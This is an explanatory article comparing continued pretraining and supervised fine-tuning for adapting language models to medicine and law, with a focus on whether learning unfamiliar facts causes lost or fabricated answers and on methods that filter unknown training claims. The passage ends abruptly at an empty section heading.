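# Does adapting a language model to medicine, law or science make it fabricate more? Continued pretraining and specialist fine-tuning compared

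## Two ways of adapting a model, and the finding that raised the question

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers who want a model for medicine, law or a branch of science usually start with an existing general model, the *parent model*, and train it further on material from the field. In *continued pretraining*, the model keeps learning to predict the next token, now in textbooks, patient records or court judgments. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns from prompts paired with the answers it should give.

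Medicine has examples of both. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, list EHR-R1, which went through continued pretraining on 3.5 million patient records, and Med-PaLM, whose developers fine-tuned it on examples that medical experts wrote or checked. Baichuan-M1 went through both kinds of training and then reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output, so it is hard to trace a fault in it to one stage.

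The worry about such training comes from a controlled experiment. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on short questions that it could not already answer, and it began to get other questions wrong, including some it used to answer correctly. Specialist texts contain many facts that a general model has not learned. If training on them has the same effect, a hospital that trains a model on its own drug list may teach it new doses but cause errors about doses it used to get right.

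### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model acquires facts by learning to predict text, not by having people enter them. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the weights (the numbers that determine the network's output, usually billions of them) to make that token slightly more probable. Some tokens are predictable from grammar alone. Others, such as the name of a capital city or the size of a dose, are predictable only if the weights hold the fact, so training gradually stores facts in the weights.

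Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed how models learn facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, into the training text. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each exposure raised the probability of the correct words almost at once, and the gain then faded as training moved on to other text. A fact is retained when new exposures arrive before the earlier gains have gone. Word-for-word repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and by the end of the run the two were about level.

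*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the number of times a fact appears in the pretraining text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it.

Variety of wording also matters. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. With one biography per person, a model of 160 million parameters got the first token of an attribute right 96% of the time in the wording it had trained on, but 15% of the time in a new wording. A model can therefore memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. With five differently worded biographies per person, the model scored 95% on new wordings.

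Where the facts sit is less settled. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes the feed-forward layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

where $x$ is a vector that represents the text so far, $f$ is a simple non-linear function, and $K$ and $V$ are matrices of weights. Each row of $K$ works as a key. When $x$ matches a key, the layer adds the corresponding row of $V$ to its output, much as a dictionary returns an entry.

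*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to describe recall as a three-step process. First, an early attention layer gathers the tokens of a name at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers then retrieve what the model has stored about that name. Finally, a late attention layer selects the attribute needed to continue the text and passes it to the position where the model makes its prediction.

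According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), there is strong evidence that feed-forward layers, also called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), store facts. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than feed-forward layers do. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues built a one-layer model in which the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, held the facts and the feed-forward layer only selected among them. On the key-value account, many facts share the same matrices, so training on one fact can disturb another. Methods that protect old facts by freezing part of the network also depend on where the facts are stored.

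### One fact, two training objectives

Suppose that a regulator has just approved a drug called dorvalimine (the name and everything about it are invented). No parent model has seen it. A textbook might introduce it like this:

> Dorvalimine is an oral medicine for gout. The usual adult dose is 40 mg once daily. Because the kidneys clear most of the drug, patients with severe renal impairment take 15 mg.

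A developer could also write the last fact as a question, "What daily dose of dorvalimine should a patient with severe renal impairment take?", with the target answer "15 mg".

Both methods lower a *loss*, a number that is large when the model gives the right tokens a low probability. For continued pretraining on a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

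where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a token given everything before it. If the model gives "15" a probability of 2%, that token adds about 3.9 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At 90% it adds about 0.1. As Wang and colleagues note, ordinary pretraining has the same objective, so continued pretraining differs from it only in the text and in the state of the weights at the start.

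For supervised fine-tuning on a prompt $P$ with a response of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(r_j \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

The model still reads the prompt, but earns nothing for predicting it. Applied to dorvalimine, with whole words standing in for tokens, the two objectives look like this:

| Method | What the model reads | What counts towards the loss |
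|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | The three-sentence passage | All 32 words, from "Dorvalimine" to the final "15 mg" |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The question, then the answer "15 mg" | The two words "15 mg", usually with a marker that ends the answer |

The renal dose is one of 32 words in the passage and one of two in the answer. Most of the other words in the passage test no knowledge of the drug, since any competent model can guess "of the" after "most". But "gout", "40" and "kidneys" are facts too, and continued pretraining trains the model on all of them. The dose is also easier to predict in the passage, because it comes after two facts that suggest a number below 40: the kidneys clear the drug, and the usual dose is 40 mg. The question includes only the drug's name and a condition.

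Training on question-answer pairs also teaches a way of responding. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that a factual training answer both teaches the model how to answer and requires it to produce particular facts. When the weights don't contain those facts, the loss falls only if the model becomes more likely to state a specific figure for which it has no basis. Training on a passage also makes an unfounded number more probable, but the passage doesn't show anyone answering a question. Only experiments can settle whether that difference protects a model trained on passages from fabricating answers.

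The difference between the two losses is partly a convention. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave prompt tokens a weight $\lambda_p$ and response tokens a weight $\lambda_r$. Setting them to 0 and 1 gives the usual fine-tuning loss, and setting both to 1 gives the pretraining loss. Over 15 combinations of model and dataset, the usual setting never produced the best average score on their general benchmarks, and the pretraining setting did so once. Leaving prompt tokens out of the loss is still common practice, and a current textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), teaches it as the way to fine-tune. Even with the same loss weights, the two methods would still differ in the kind of text they use, how much of it they use, and how often each fact is repeated.

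### The experiment of 2024

Several researchers had conjectured that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not yet had any instruction training. They used EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where was [person] born?" and "What is the capital of [place]?" The task was *closed-book question answering*, in which the model has to answer from its weights, with no documents or search.

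To find out what the model knew beforehand, they asked it each question with four solved examples of the same type, using ten different sets of examples in turn. For each set, they recorded 16 answers sampled with some randomness and one greedy answer, which the model forms by always taking the most probable next token. That makes 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. Their scheme, SliCK, sorts the questions into four levels.

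| Level | Result when the parent model answers | Training questions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is right with all ten sets of examples | 19,528 |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is right with some sets but not all | 20,674 |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never right, but at least one sampled answer is | 13,825 |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 27,673 |

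The fact that Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind was HighlyKnown. The capital of Toledo District in Belize was MaybeKnown, since the model sometimes answered Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan. Facts in the first three levels count as known.

The researchers then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, varying only the share of Unknown questions and keeping the mix of question types constant. They trained the model on each set for up to 50 epochs (full passes through the data), by which time it reproduced every training answer. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model could do well on them only by using what it had learned in pretraining.

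The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones. As it learned more Unknown facts after that, its accuracy on other questions fell.

Long training might have caused that fall by itself, so Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown questions from each training set and trained again on the rest. This time, 50 epochs barely reduced accuracy. When the Unknown questions were included, the loss grew with their share, up to about 14 percentage points. At the early peak, removing them made almost no difference, so the unknown facts did little harm until the model learned them.

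A linear regression over all the training sets and epochs put figures on this:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s count the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). By this formula, learning all the Unknown examples in a set that is half Unknown should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. When the model was trained on such a set, its accuracy fell from 43.0% at its early peak to 38.8% at the end of training, a drop of 4.2 points.

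The harm also extended to question types absent from training. On seven held-out types, such as who founded a company or who wrote a book, the fall was smaller, at most about 6 points. A second regression gave coefficients of 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for Unknown ones.

Stopping training at the peak avoids most of the damage, but the model then misses most of the new facts. That is a problem for a developer who wants the model to know the dose of dorvalimine, though not for one who only wants to teach it a format. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer about 40% of the test questions, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8% from the early peak to the end of training.

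They tested only one model, with one-line answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) has since reproduced the effect on the newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

### Lost answers, fabricated answers and overconfidence

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several failures that need not occur together. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers by whether the model holds the right answer in its weights and how certain it is of the wrong one. A model can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when it demonstrably has the right one in its weights, and *HACK* reports such cases in models with and without instruction training. This scheme describes one model at one moment. Judging an adaptation requires comparing the original model with the adapted one, and three outcomes of that comparison need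 separate names.

A *lost answer* is a wrong answer to a question that the parent model got right. For example, the parent might correctly give 4 grams as the usual maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult, and the model might give 6 grams after training on dorvalimine. The fact may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but the model may fail to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues treat both cases alike.

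A *fabricated answer* is a specific falsehood about something the model never learned. If a user asks the adapted model for the dose of another new drug, one that none of its training texts mention, it may reply "20 mg twice daily" when it should have *abstained*, meaning declined to answer or replied "I don't know". *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, treats this as a particular danger in healthcare and law, where rare terms appear frequently and users often lack the expertise to catch a mistake.

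*Overconfidence* is a fault of *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that assigns 95% confidence to a set of answers is overconfident if only 60% of them are correct, whatever caused the errors. Training can make a model more overconfident while its accuracy stays the same or improves.

The 2024 experiment measured lost answers. It defined a hallucination as a question the model could answer after pretraining but not after fine-tuning. Its main measure, accuracy on the whole test set, is indirect because it includes questions the parent model could not answer and compares fine-tuned models with each other. The breakdown by level is more direct. The parent model answers HighlyKnown questions correctly every time, by definition. After training to the end on Unknown facts alone, it got 55.8% of them right, compared with 98.4% after equally long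 training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Training on new facts therefore made the model lose roughly two in five of its most secure answers.

The experiment provides much less evidence about fabrication. Except in the "I don't know" variant, the models answered every question, so they already guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, and the experiment could not detect a greater tendency to guess. Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the model learns to give answers that have no basis in its knowledge, and they cite the spread of the damage to unrelated types of question as support. That spread is also consistent with a simpler explanation, in which new facts overwrite old ones that share the same weights. The experiment did not measure confidence either, so conclusions about calibration need separate evidence.

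### Why a specialist corpus may behave differently

Gekhman and colleagues left continued pretraining to future research. Even when a developer uses a medical or legal corpus for fine-tuning, it differs in several ways from the training sets in their study.

A clinical guideline or an example answer of several paragraphs holds dozens of claims, some familiar to the model and some not, each with context around it. Becker and colleagues tested long answers in general chat data. They trained Qwen3-4B on answers to the same prompts while varying how many of the factual claims the parent model could already recall. When it could recall all of them, 84.7% of the claims in the trained model's descriptions of people, places and other subjects were correct. The figure was 78.7% when half were unknown and 79.0% when all were. Unfamiliar facts therefore reduced accuracy in long answers too, but accuracy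 did not fall steadily as their share rose. The measure is also different, because a false claim in a description may mean that the model lost a correct answer it had before or that it fabricated one. The model trained only on familiar claims also refused more often and gave fewer correct facts in total, so part of its higher accuracy came from answering less.

Facts recur in different wordings, as the usual dose of a common drug does across textbooks, guidelines, trial reports and patient leaflets. The 2024 experiment instead trained the model on each fact in a single wording, up to 50 times. Judging by Wang and colleagues' work with biographies, varied repetition should make the new facts far more usable. Its effect on the facts the model already knew could go either way, because learning a fact properly may require smaller forced changes to the weights or may mean more change overall.

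Specialist material also teaches skills, such as weighing symptoms or applying a legal rule to a case. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) sorted the questions in 11 biomedical test collections and found that 32.8% required complex reasoning, while the rest relied mainly on factual recall. If adaptation improves a model's reasoning, its exam score can rise even as it loses individual facts. The 2024 experiment's questions required almost no reasoning, so gains in reasoning could not have hidden a loss of facts in its accuracy figures.

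Lastly, the parent model can already recall much of what is in the new training text, because general models have trained on huge amounts of medical and legal text. Becker and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-4B could already recall 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims in their chat data. The share is probably lower for a specialist corpus, by an amount that will vary with the field and the parent model.

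The share of unknown facts in the training data matters because known facts seem to offset the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also trained on a set with the natural mix of their question collection, about a third of it Unknown. After 50 epochs the model still answered 95.5% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, down from 98.0% at the early peak, and its overall accuracy fell only from 43.5% to 41.8%. The drop to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions came from training on unknown facts alone, and no textbook consists entirely of facts that are new to a model. Predicting how a corpus will affect a model therefore requires knowing how much of that corpus the model can already recall.

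## How to tell which specialist facts a model does not know

Whether a specialist corpus is full of unknown facts depends on what counts as knowing one, because a model can hold a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They called a fact *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it in the original article. They called it *known* only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it without that passage, two of them asked in reverse (who played a first gig at this club, as well as where this band played its first gig). If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers among eight samples for question $q$, the two definitions are

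$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in \mathcal{E} \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ holds the two tasks that include the passage and $Q$ the four questions that don't. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were nearly as likely to be encoded as popular ones, yet the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points. Some of what looks new to a model in a specialist text may therefore be in its weights already. Nobody has shown whether training on such a fact does the same harm as training on one that is truly absent.

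Developers often adapt much smaller models, and many medical facts are more obscure than those in Wikipedia. In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned entries in a large medical database into simple statements, three false for every true one, and asked models to judge whether each was true. The Llama 3 models they tested, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, accepted only 39% of the true statements. Their overall accuracy was 68%, below the 75% they would have scored by calling every statement false. Accuracy was notably worse on rare conditions. Even GPT-4o-mini, among the best performers, agreed that a multivitamin tablet contained the cholesterol drug Lipitor.

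*HIVMedQA* (2025) tested models on clinical questions about HIV and found that they were better at factual recall than at comprehension or reasoning. Medically tuned models did no better than general ones, and several of the best performers had 27 billion parameters or more. These results give a reason to doubt that a parent model lacks the specialist facts, especially when the model is large and the disease is well documented. The premise is most plausible for small models and rare facts.

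Much specialist text also contains no facts worth learning. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that an adapted model had memorised 118 instances of drug information and 39 of patient care guidance, but also boilerplate such as the sourcing notice on a website's drug pages.

### Four kinds of new material

"New to the model" covers several situations that may affect training differently.

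| What is new | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| An entity | Dorvalimine, the invented gout drug | A court judgment from last week |
| A fact about a familiar entity | A newly discovered side effect of metformin | A new filing deadline in an old statute |
| A fact that contradicts the model's answer | The part of the kidney that reabsorbs a fifth of the potassium | The US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes |
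| A skill or format | Writing a discharge summary from ward notes | Picking out the holding of a cited case |

A new court judgment also comes with a citation, an arbitrary string that models rarely know. When a new fact contradicts what the model has learned, training has to make the old answer less likely as well as the new one more likely, whereas a fact about a new entity has no old answer to displace. Learning a skill may require no new facts, so a filter for unknown facts should not flag examples that teach one.

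The kidney example comes from *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The reference answer was the thick ascending limb, but the model's sampled answers named one of two other parts of the kidney tubule. For each medical training question, the researchers sampled ten answers and computed two scores. *Alignment* is the share of answers that agree with the reference, as judged by a small model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another. *Consistency* is high when the answers agree with each other.

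Together, the scores can separate ignorance from error, because varied wrong answers suggest the model is guessing, while ten identical ones suggest a firm mistake. The researchers' combined method adds the scores instead, so a training answer that flatly contradicts the model's answer can rank above the answer to a question where the model is only guessing.

Medical advice changes, and an archive of papers contains outdated findings alongside the newer ones that contradict them. Continued pretraining on such an archive can therefore reinforce an old answer as well as correct it. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tests for outdated medical knowledge in several models, including PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, which were both further trained on biomedical papers.

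### Probing a long answer claim by claim

When each training answer is a single fact, repeated sampling is enough to classify it as known or unknown to the model, as in the SliCK scheme of the 2024 experiment. CogCalib, a fine-tuning method aimed at calibration, uses the training loss instead. A paragraph of medical advice is harder to classify because it may contain both known and unknown claims.

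Becker and colleagues developed Recall Rewrite, a procedure for identifying facts a model does not know. They applied it to 3,468 prompts with human-written answers from OASST1, an open collection of chat data, with Qwen3-4B as the parent model. GPT-5 mini performed every step except answering the probing questions.

1. It split each answer into single claims and set aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and inferences from the prompt. Of 64,301 claims, 39,853 (62%) depended on knowledge.
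2. For each of these, it wrote five questions that make sense without the original prompt.
3. The parent model answered each question twice, with some randomness.
4. GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer entailed the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated.
5. After applying a rule to the ten verdicts, it rewrote the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

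Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the numbers of entailing and contradicting answers to question $j$. The parent model "consistently recalls" a claim if

$$\left|\{j : e_j \geq 1\}\right| \geq 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left|\{j : d_j \geq 1\}\right| \leq 2$$

At least two questions must get an entailing answer, in case one question gives the answer away. At most two may get a contradicting answer, because vague questions can have several valid answers.

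One of the claims was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The model answered five questions about it twice each. Seven of the ten answers entailed the claim, and three contradicted it, naming Lwów, Kraków and Lublin. The three errors were on different questions, so all five questions had at least one answer that entailed the claim, which met the first condition. But three questions also had an answer that contradicted it, and the second condition allows only two, so the procedure removed the claim. With the same totals, the claim would have passed if two of the errors had been on the same question.

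The removed claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe was a clearer case. The claim was true, but the parent model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of the universe's matter and energy combined.

The estimate that the parent model knew 79.4% of the knowledge-dependent claims depends heavily on the thresholds. A stricter rule, which required two entailing answers to each of three questions, counted 53.6% as known, and a version that ignored contradictions counted 84.7%. The share counted as unknown therefore ranges from 15% to 46% for the same model and data. A similar figure for a medical corpus would be hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to calculate it.

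The verdicts also contain errors. Of the 8,199 removed claims, 392 had at least six entailing answers out of ten, and another 1,575 had no contradicting answer. Some of those 1,575 reflected real gaps in the model's knowledge, but others were removed because of wording. For example, the parent model described "language models" when the claim concerned *large* language models, and the judge marked most of its answers as unrelated.

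### What happens when the unknown claims are removed

Becker and colleagues then fine-tuned the parent model on the rewritten answers and compared it with models trained on other versions of the same data. FLAME, an earlier method, replaces the human answer with one generated by the parent model, on the assumption that a model's own text stays within its knowledge. UNIT, in the version they used, deletes claims to which the parent model assigns a low probability. They tested the models on WildHalu, which contains questions about 500 real subjects of many kinds, and on Biography, which contains requests for biographies of 500 people.

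| Training answers | WildHalu: correct claims | Share correct | Refusals | Biography: correct claims | Share correct | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, unchanged | 8,059 | 76.6% | 2 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| FLAME | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 |
| UNIT | 8,111 | 81.2% | 0 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 84.2% | 55 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable answers, but it reduced the total number of correct claims by about a quarter on WildHalu and by half on Biography. UNIT improved reliability less but lost almost no correct claims. FLAME made answers slightly less reliable, probably because it trains the parent model on its own answers, which contain false claims.

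Most of the refusals were well placed. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 252 people. The ordinary fine-tuned model answered for 248 of them, and in 224 of those cases fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer. The filter prevented many such fabrications, but it also blocked correct medical information. When asked about Lovenox, a common drug against blood clots, the ordinary model made 21 claims, all correct, and the Recall Rewrite model refused.

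In a separate test, the model refused 66.3% of questions about invented concepts, up from 43.9%, and more of its refusals were of questions that it should have answered.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have made at least one fact harder for the model to retrieve. The ordinary fine-tuned model described Monocle3, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells, as an implant for Parkinson's disease. The Recall Rewrite model described it correctly. Both came from the same parent model, so the parent's weights probably held enough information to get it right.

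The rewriting had also added 302 refusals to the training data, which could explain the model's caution even if unknown facts played no part. In one of two further experiments on this question, Becker and colleagues kept the default filter but cut the refusals to 100. The model then refused 66 times on Biography, and 43.9% of its claims were correct. So more than half of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on that test (from 36.0% to 56.2%) came from the extra examples of refusing.

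The other experiment is the controlled comparison, which varied the share of known claims in the training data and kept 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in every version. On Biography, 51.8% of claims were correct when the training answers contained only known claims, 39.5% when half were unknown and 39.1% when all were. The models refused 214, 13 and 4 times respectively. All had trained on the same number of refusals, so the unknown claims elsewhere in the data largely cancelled the effect of those examples. This is good evidence that training on unknown claims encourages a model to answer when it should abstain. The evidence that it also makes a model lose correct answers is weaker, because the experiment did not track facts that the parent model could recall. The training answers also differed in length, from 16.5 claims per answer with only known claims to 12.6 with only unknown ones.

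Raising the share of unknown claims above 50% did little further damage. If the same is true of specialist data, a filter that lowers the unknown share from 90% to 60% may help very little.

### Selecting whole examples by difficulty

Claim-level probing cost only $44 for this small dataset, but it needs ten answers and ten judgements for every claim. *3DS* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used a coarser method on 1.9 million Chinese medical examples. The model to be trained first rates the quality of each example, and the method discards those with low ratings. The method then computes perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, for the question, the model's own answer and the reference answer. The reference answer's perplexity is the exponential of the usual fine-tuning loss, $e^{\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}$. The method keeps examples that fall in a middle band on all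 three measures, such as the 25th to the 75th percentile, and picks 5,000 varied ones.

Perplexity averages over the whole answer, so it can miss a single unknown fact. If a model gives every token of a 50-token answer a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of those tokens is instead a dose to which the model gives a probability of 2%, the perplexity rises to only 1.20, and unusual phrasing could easily raise it as much. Ding and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to tokens that later tokens attend to.

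In the main test of 3DS, training on all 1.9 million examples lowered the average score of four models on two medical exams from 58.5% to 51.0%. Training on 5,000 random examples gave 58.0%, and training on the examples 3DS selected gave 60.6%. The full set was noisy and training on it was far longer, so the large drop does not measure the harm from unknown facts. In a smaller pilot that addresses the question more directly, Llama 3 8B scored 41.7% on one exam before training, 40.6% after training on the examples it rated hardest, and 41.8% after training on those of medium difficulty. The drop after training on the hardest examples fits the theory, but it is only about one point.

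The legal result reflects skill more than knowledge. On CaseHOLD, where a model picks the correct holding of a cited case, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 73.4% with randomly chosen training examples and to 76.1% with 3DS, so most of the gain came without selecting examples by difficulty. When Zhong and colleagues compared methods on English medical data, 3DS scored slightly below random selection for all three models they tried. They were promoting a rival method, but the result suggests that difficulty bands tuned on one dataset may not work on another.

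### Human-written or model-generated text

If training on unfamiliar facts causes fabrication, a model might fabricate less after training on its own text, errors included, than on accurate text by people. FLAME's results count against this idea, but *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found support for it after filtering the generated text. The study fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on descriptions of people, plots and medical terms, using either Wikipedia text or the model's own writing. One filter kept claims that the Wikipedia article supported. The other used a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

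Before this training, 33.2% of Llama 2 7B's claims about medical terms were correct. That rose to 48.9% after training on Wikipedia text and 65.1% after training on its own text filtered by the probe. The filtered text worked better even though it contained more errors than the data checked against Wikipedia.

All of these gains came with much shorter answers. Before training, the model made about 68 claims per answer, of which roughly 23 were correct. After training on Wikipedia text it made 12, about six of them correct, and after training on the probe-filtered text it made nine, again with about six correct. The probe-filtered text therefore led to roughly half as many false claims as the Wikipedia text, with about the same number of true ones. Part of the difference may come from repetition, because training on the Wikipedia text ran ten times as long to make up for having one document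 per subject instead of the ten the model had generated. If unknown facts cause harm only once the model has learned them, as in the 2024 experiment, the longer training would have put the Wikipedia text at a disadvantage.

### What a filter throws away

If the parent model were asked five probing questions about dorvalimine, it would almost certainly get them all wrong. Recall Rewrite would delete "15 mg" from the training answer and probably leave a refusal. The model would then be less likely to invent a dose for some other drug, but it would not learn dorvalimine's dose, which the developer wanted to teach it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* acknowledges that, in a field the model knows nothing about, its method might reduce false claims only by making the model decline to answer.

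In *KaFT*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured part of this harm on MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. They asked each model every training question 100 times, with the options in ten different orders, and divided the questions into quarters by how often the model was right. After training on the least-known quarter alone, Llama 3 8B scored 25.1% on the test questions it had known best, about the same as guessing. After training on the best-known quarter, it scored 98.8% on them. Training on about 2,500 exam questions is unlikely to have erased so much medical knowledge. More probably, the model stopped relying on whatever it had used to choose answers, because that had led to the wrong option on nearly every question in the least-known quarter.

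Removing that quarter from the full training set did not bring a matching benefit. In three of the four models tested, it lowered accuracy on MedQA itself compared with training on everything, for example from 59.9% to 58.4% for Mistral 7B. Averaged over six medical exams, removal helped three of the four models, by at most 1.6 points. Keeping the two least-known quarters, with one at a tenth of the normal training weight and the other at half, gave higher average accuracy than removal in all four models. So including some unfamiliar material in a specialist dataset appears to help when it is mixed with familiar material.

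Exam averages don't show whether a model learned the particular facts that a filter would have removed, and none of these studies tested that. Becker and colleagues consider fine-tuning a poor way to add facts and recommend document search or continued pretraining instead. A developer who chooses continued pretraining should probe the model again afterward, before fine-tuning, because the model may by then recall the dose of dorvalimine, and that fact would no longer need to be filtered out.

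## Supervised tuning on question-answer pairs: how new facts disturb old ones

Becker and colleagues filtered out new facts. A developer who wants a model to learn new facts cannot do this, so it matters why learning them makes the model worse at recalling old ones. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations, which can all be true.

One possible explanation is behavioural. Fine-tuning rewards an answer to every training question, including those the model has no basis for answering, so it learns to answer such questions anyway. Another is that a network of fixed size can store only so much, so new facts push out old ones. The last is interference. A model represents similar subjects in similar ways, so changing the weights to link a new town to Greece also shifts its answers about similar towns it learned earlier.

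| Explanation | What should increase the damage | Which old answers should suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Answering regardless | More questions the model cannot answer, whatever their subject | Answers of every kind |
| Storage | More new facts, or a smaller or fuller model | Answers of every kind |
| Interference | New subjects that resemble old ones | Answers about similar subjects |

### The default guess

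Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave the behavioural explanation a precise form. When the weights hold nothing that links a question to its answer, a model can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. The best it can do is a single "blind guess" for all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

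where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ contains the unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer to question $x_i$, and $P$ is a distribution over answers that ignores the question. With the usual fine-tuning loss, the solution is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. If 60% of the unfamiliar dose questions in a training set have the answer "20 mg", the model should give "20 mg" a probability of about 60% for any drug it doesn't recognise.

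Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. One training set spread the correct letters evenly over A to D. Another kept the familiar questions unchanged, but the unfamiliar ones all had B or C as the answer. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the even mix moved towards 25% for each letter, while those of the other model moved towards 50% each for B and C.

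With open trivia questions, they labelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. They trained another model on the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity, and its tendency to abstain did not depend on what it knew. The first model therefore learned when to abstain because its "I don't know" labels were paired with unfamiliar questions.

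This is good evidence about fabricated answers. It explains lost answers less well, because the same models still answered most familiar questions correctly.

### Room for more facts

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store about 3 billion bits. A fact that links a random eight-character identifier to one of roughly 200 countries takes about 40 bits. A million such facts would use little more than 1% of that capacity, so fine-tuning should rarely run out of space unless pretraining has already filled the model.

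Fine-tuning can make a model worse at what it learned earlier, at least if the model is very small. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained transformers with 6 million parameters and then fine-tuned them on Spanish text, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one only by getting worse at the other. Some developers train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, so a hospital that adapts one may find it has little spare capacity for new material. But the experiment measured how well the models predicted general text and did not track individual facts.

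### A cleaner version of the 2024 experiment

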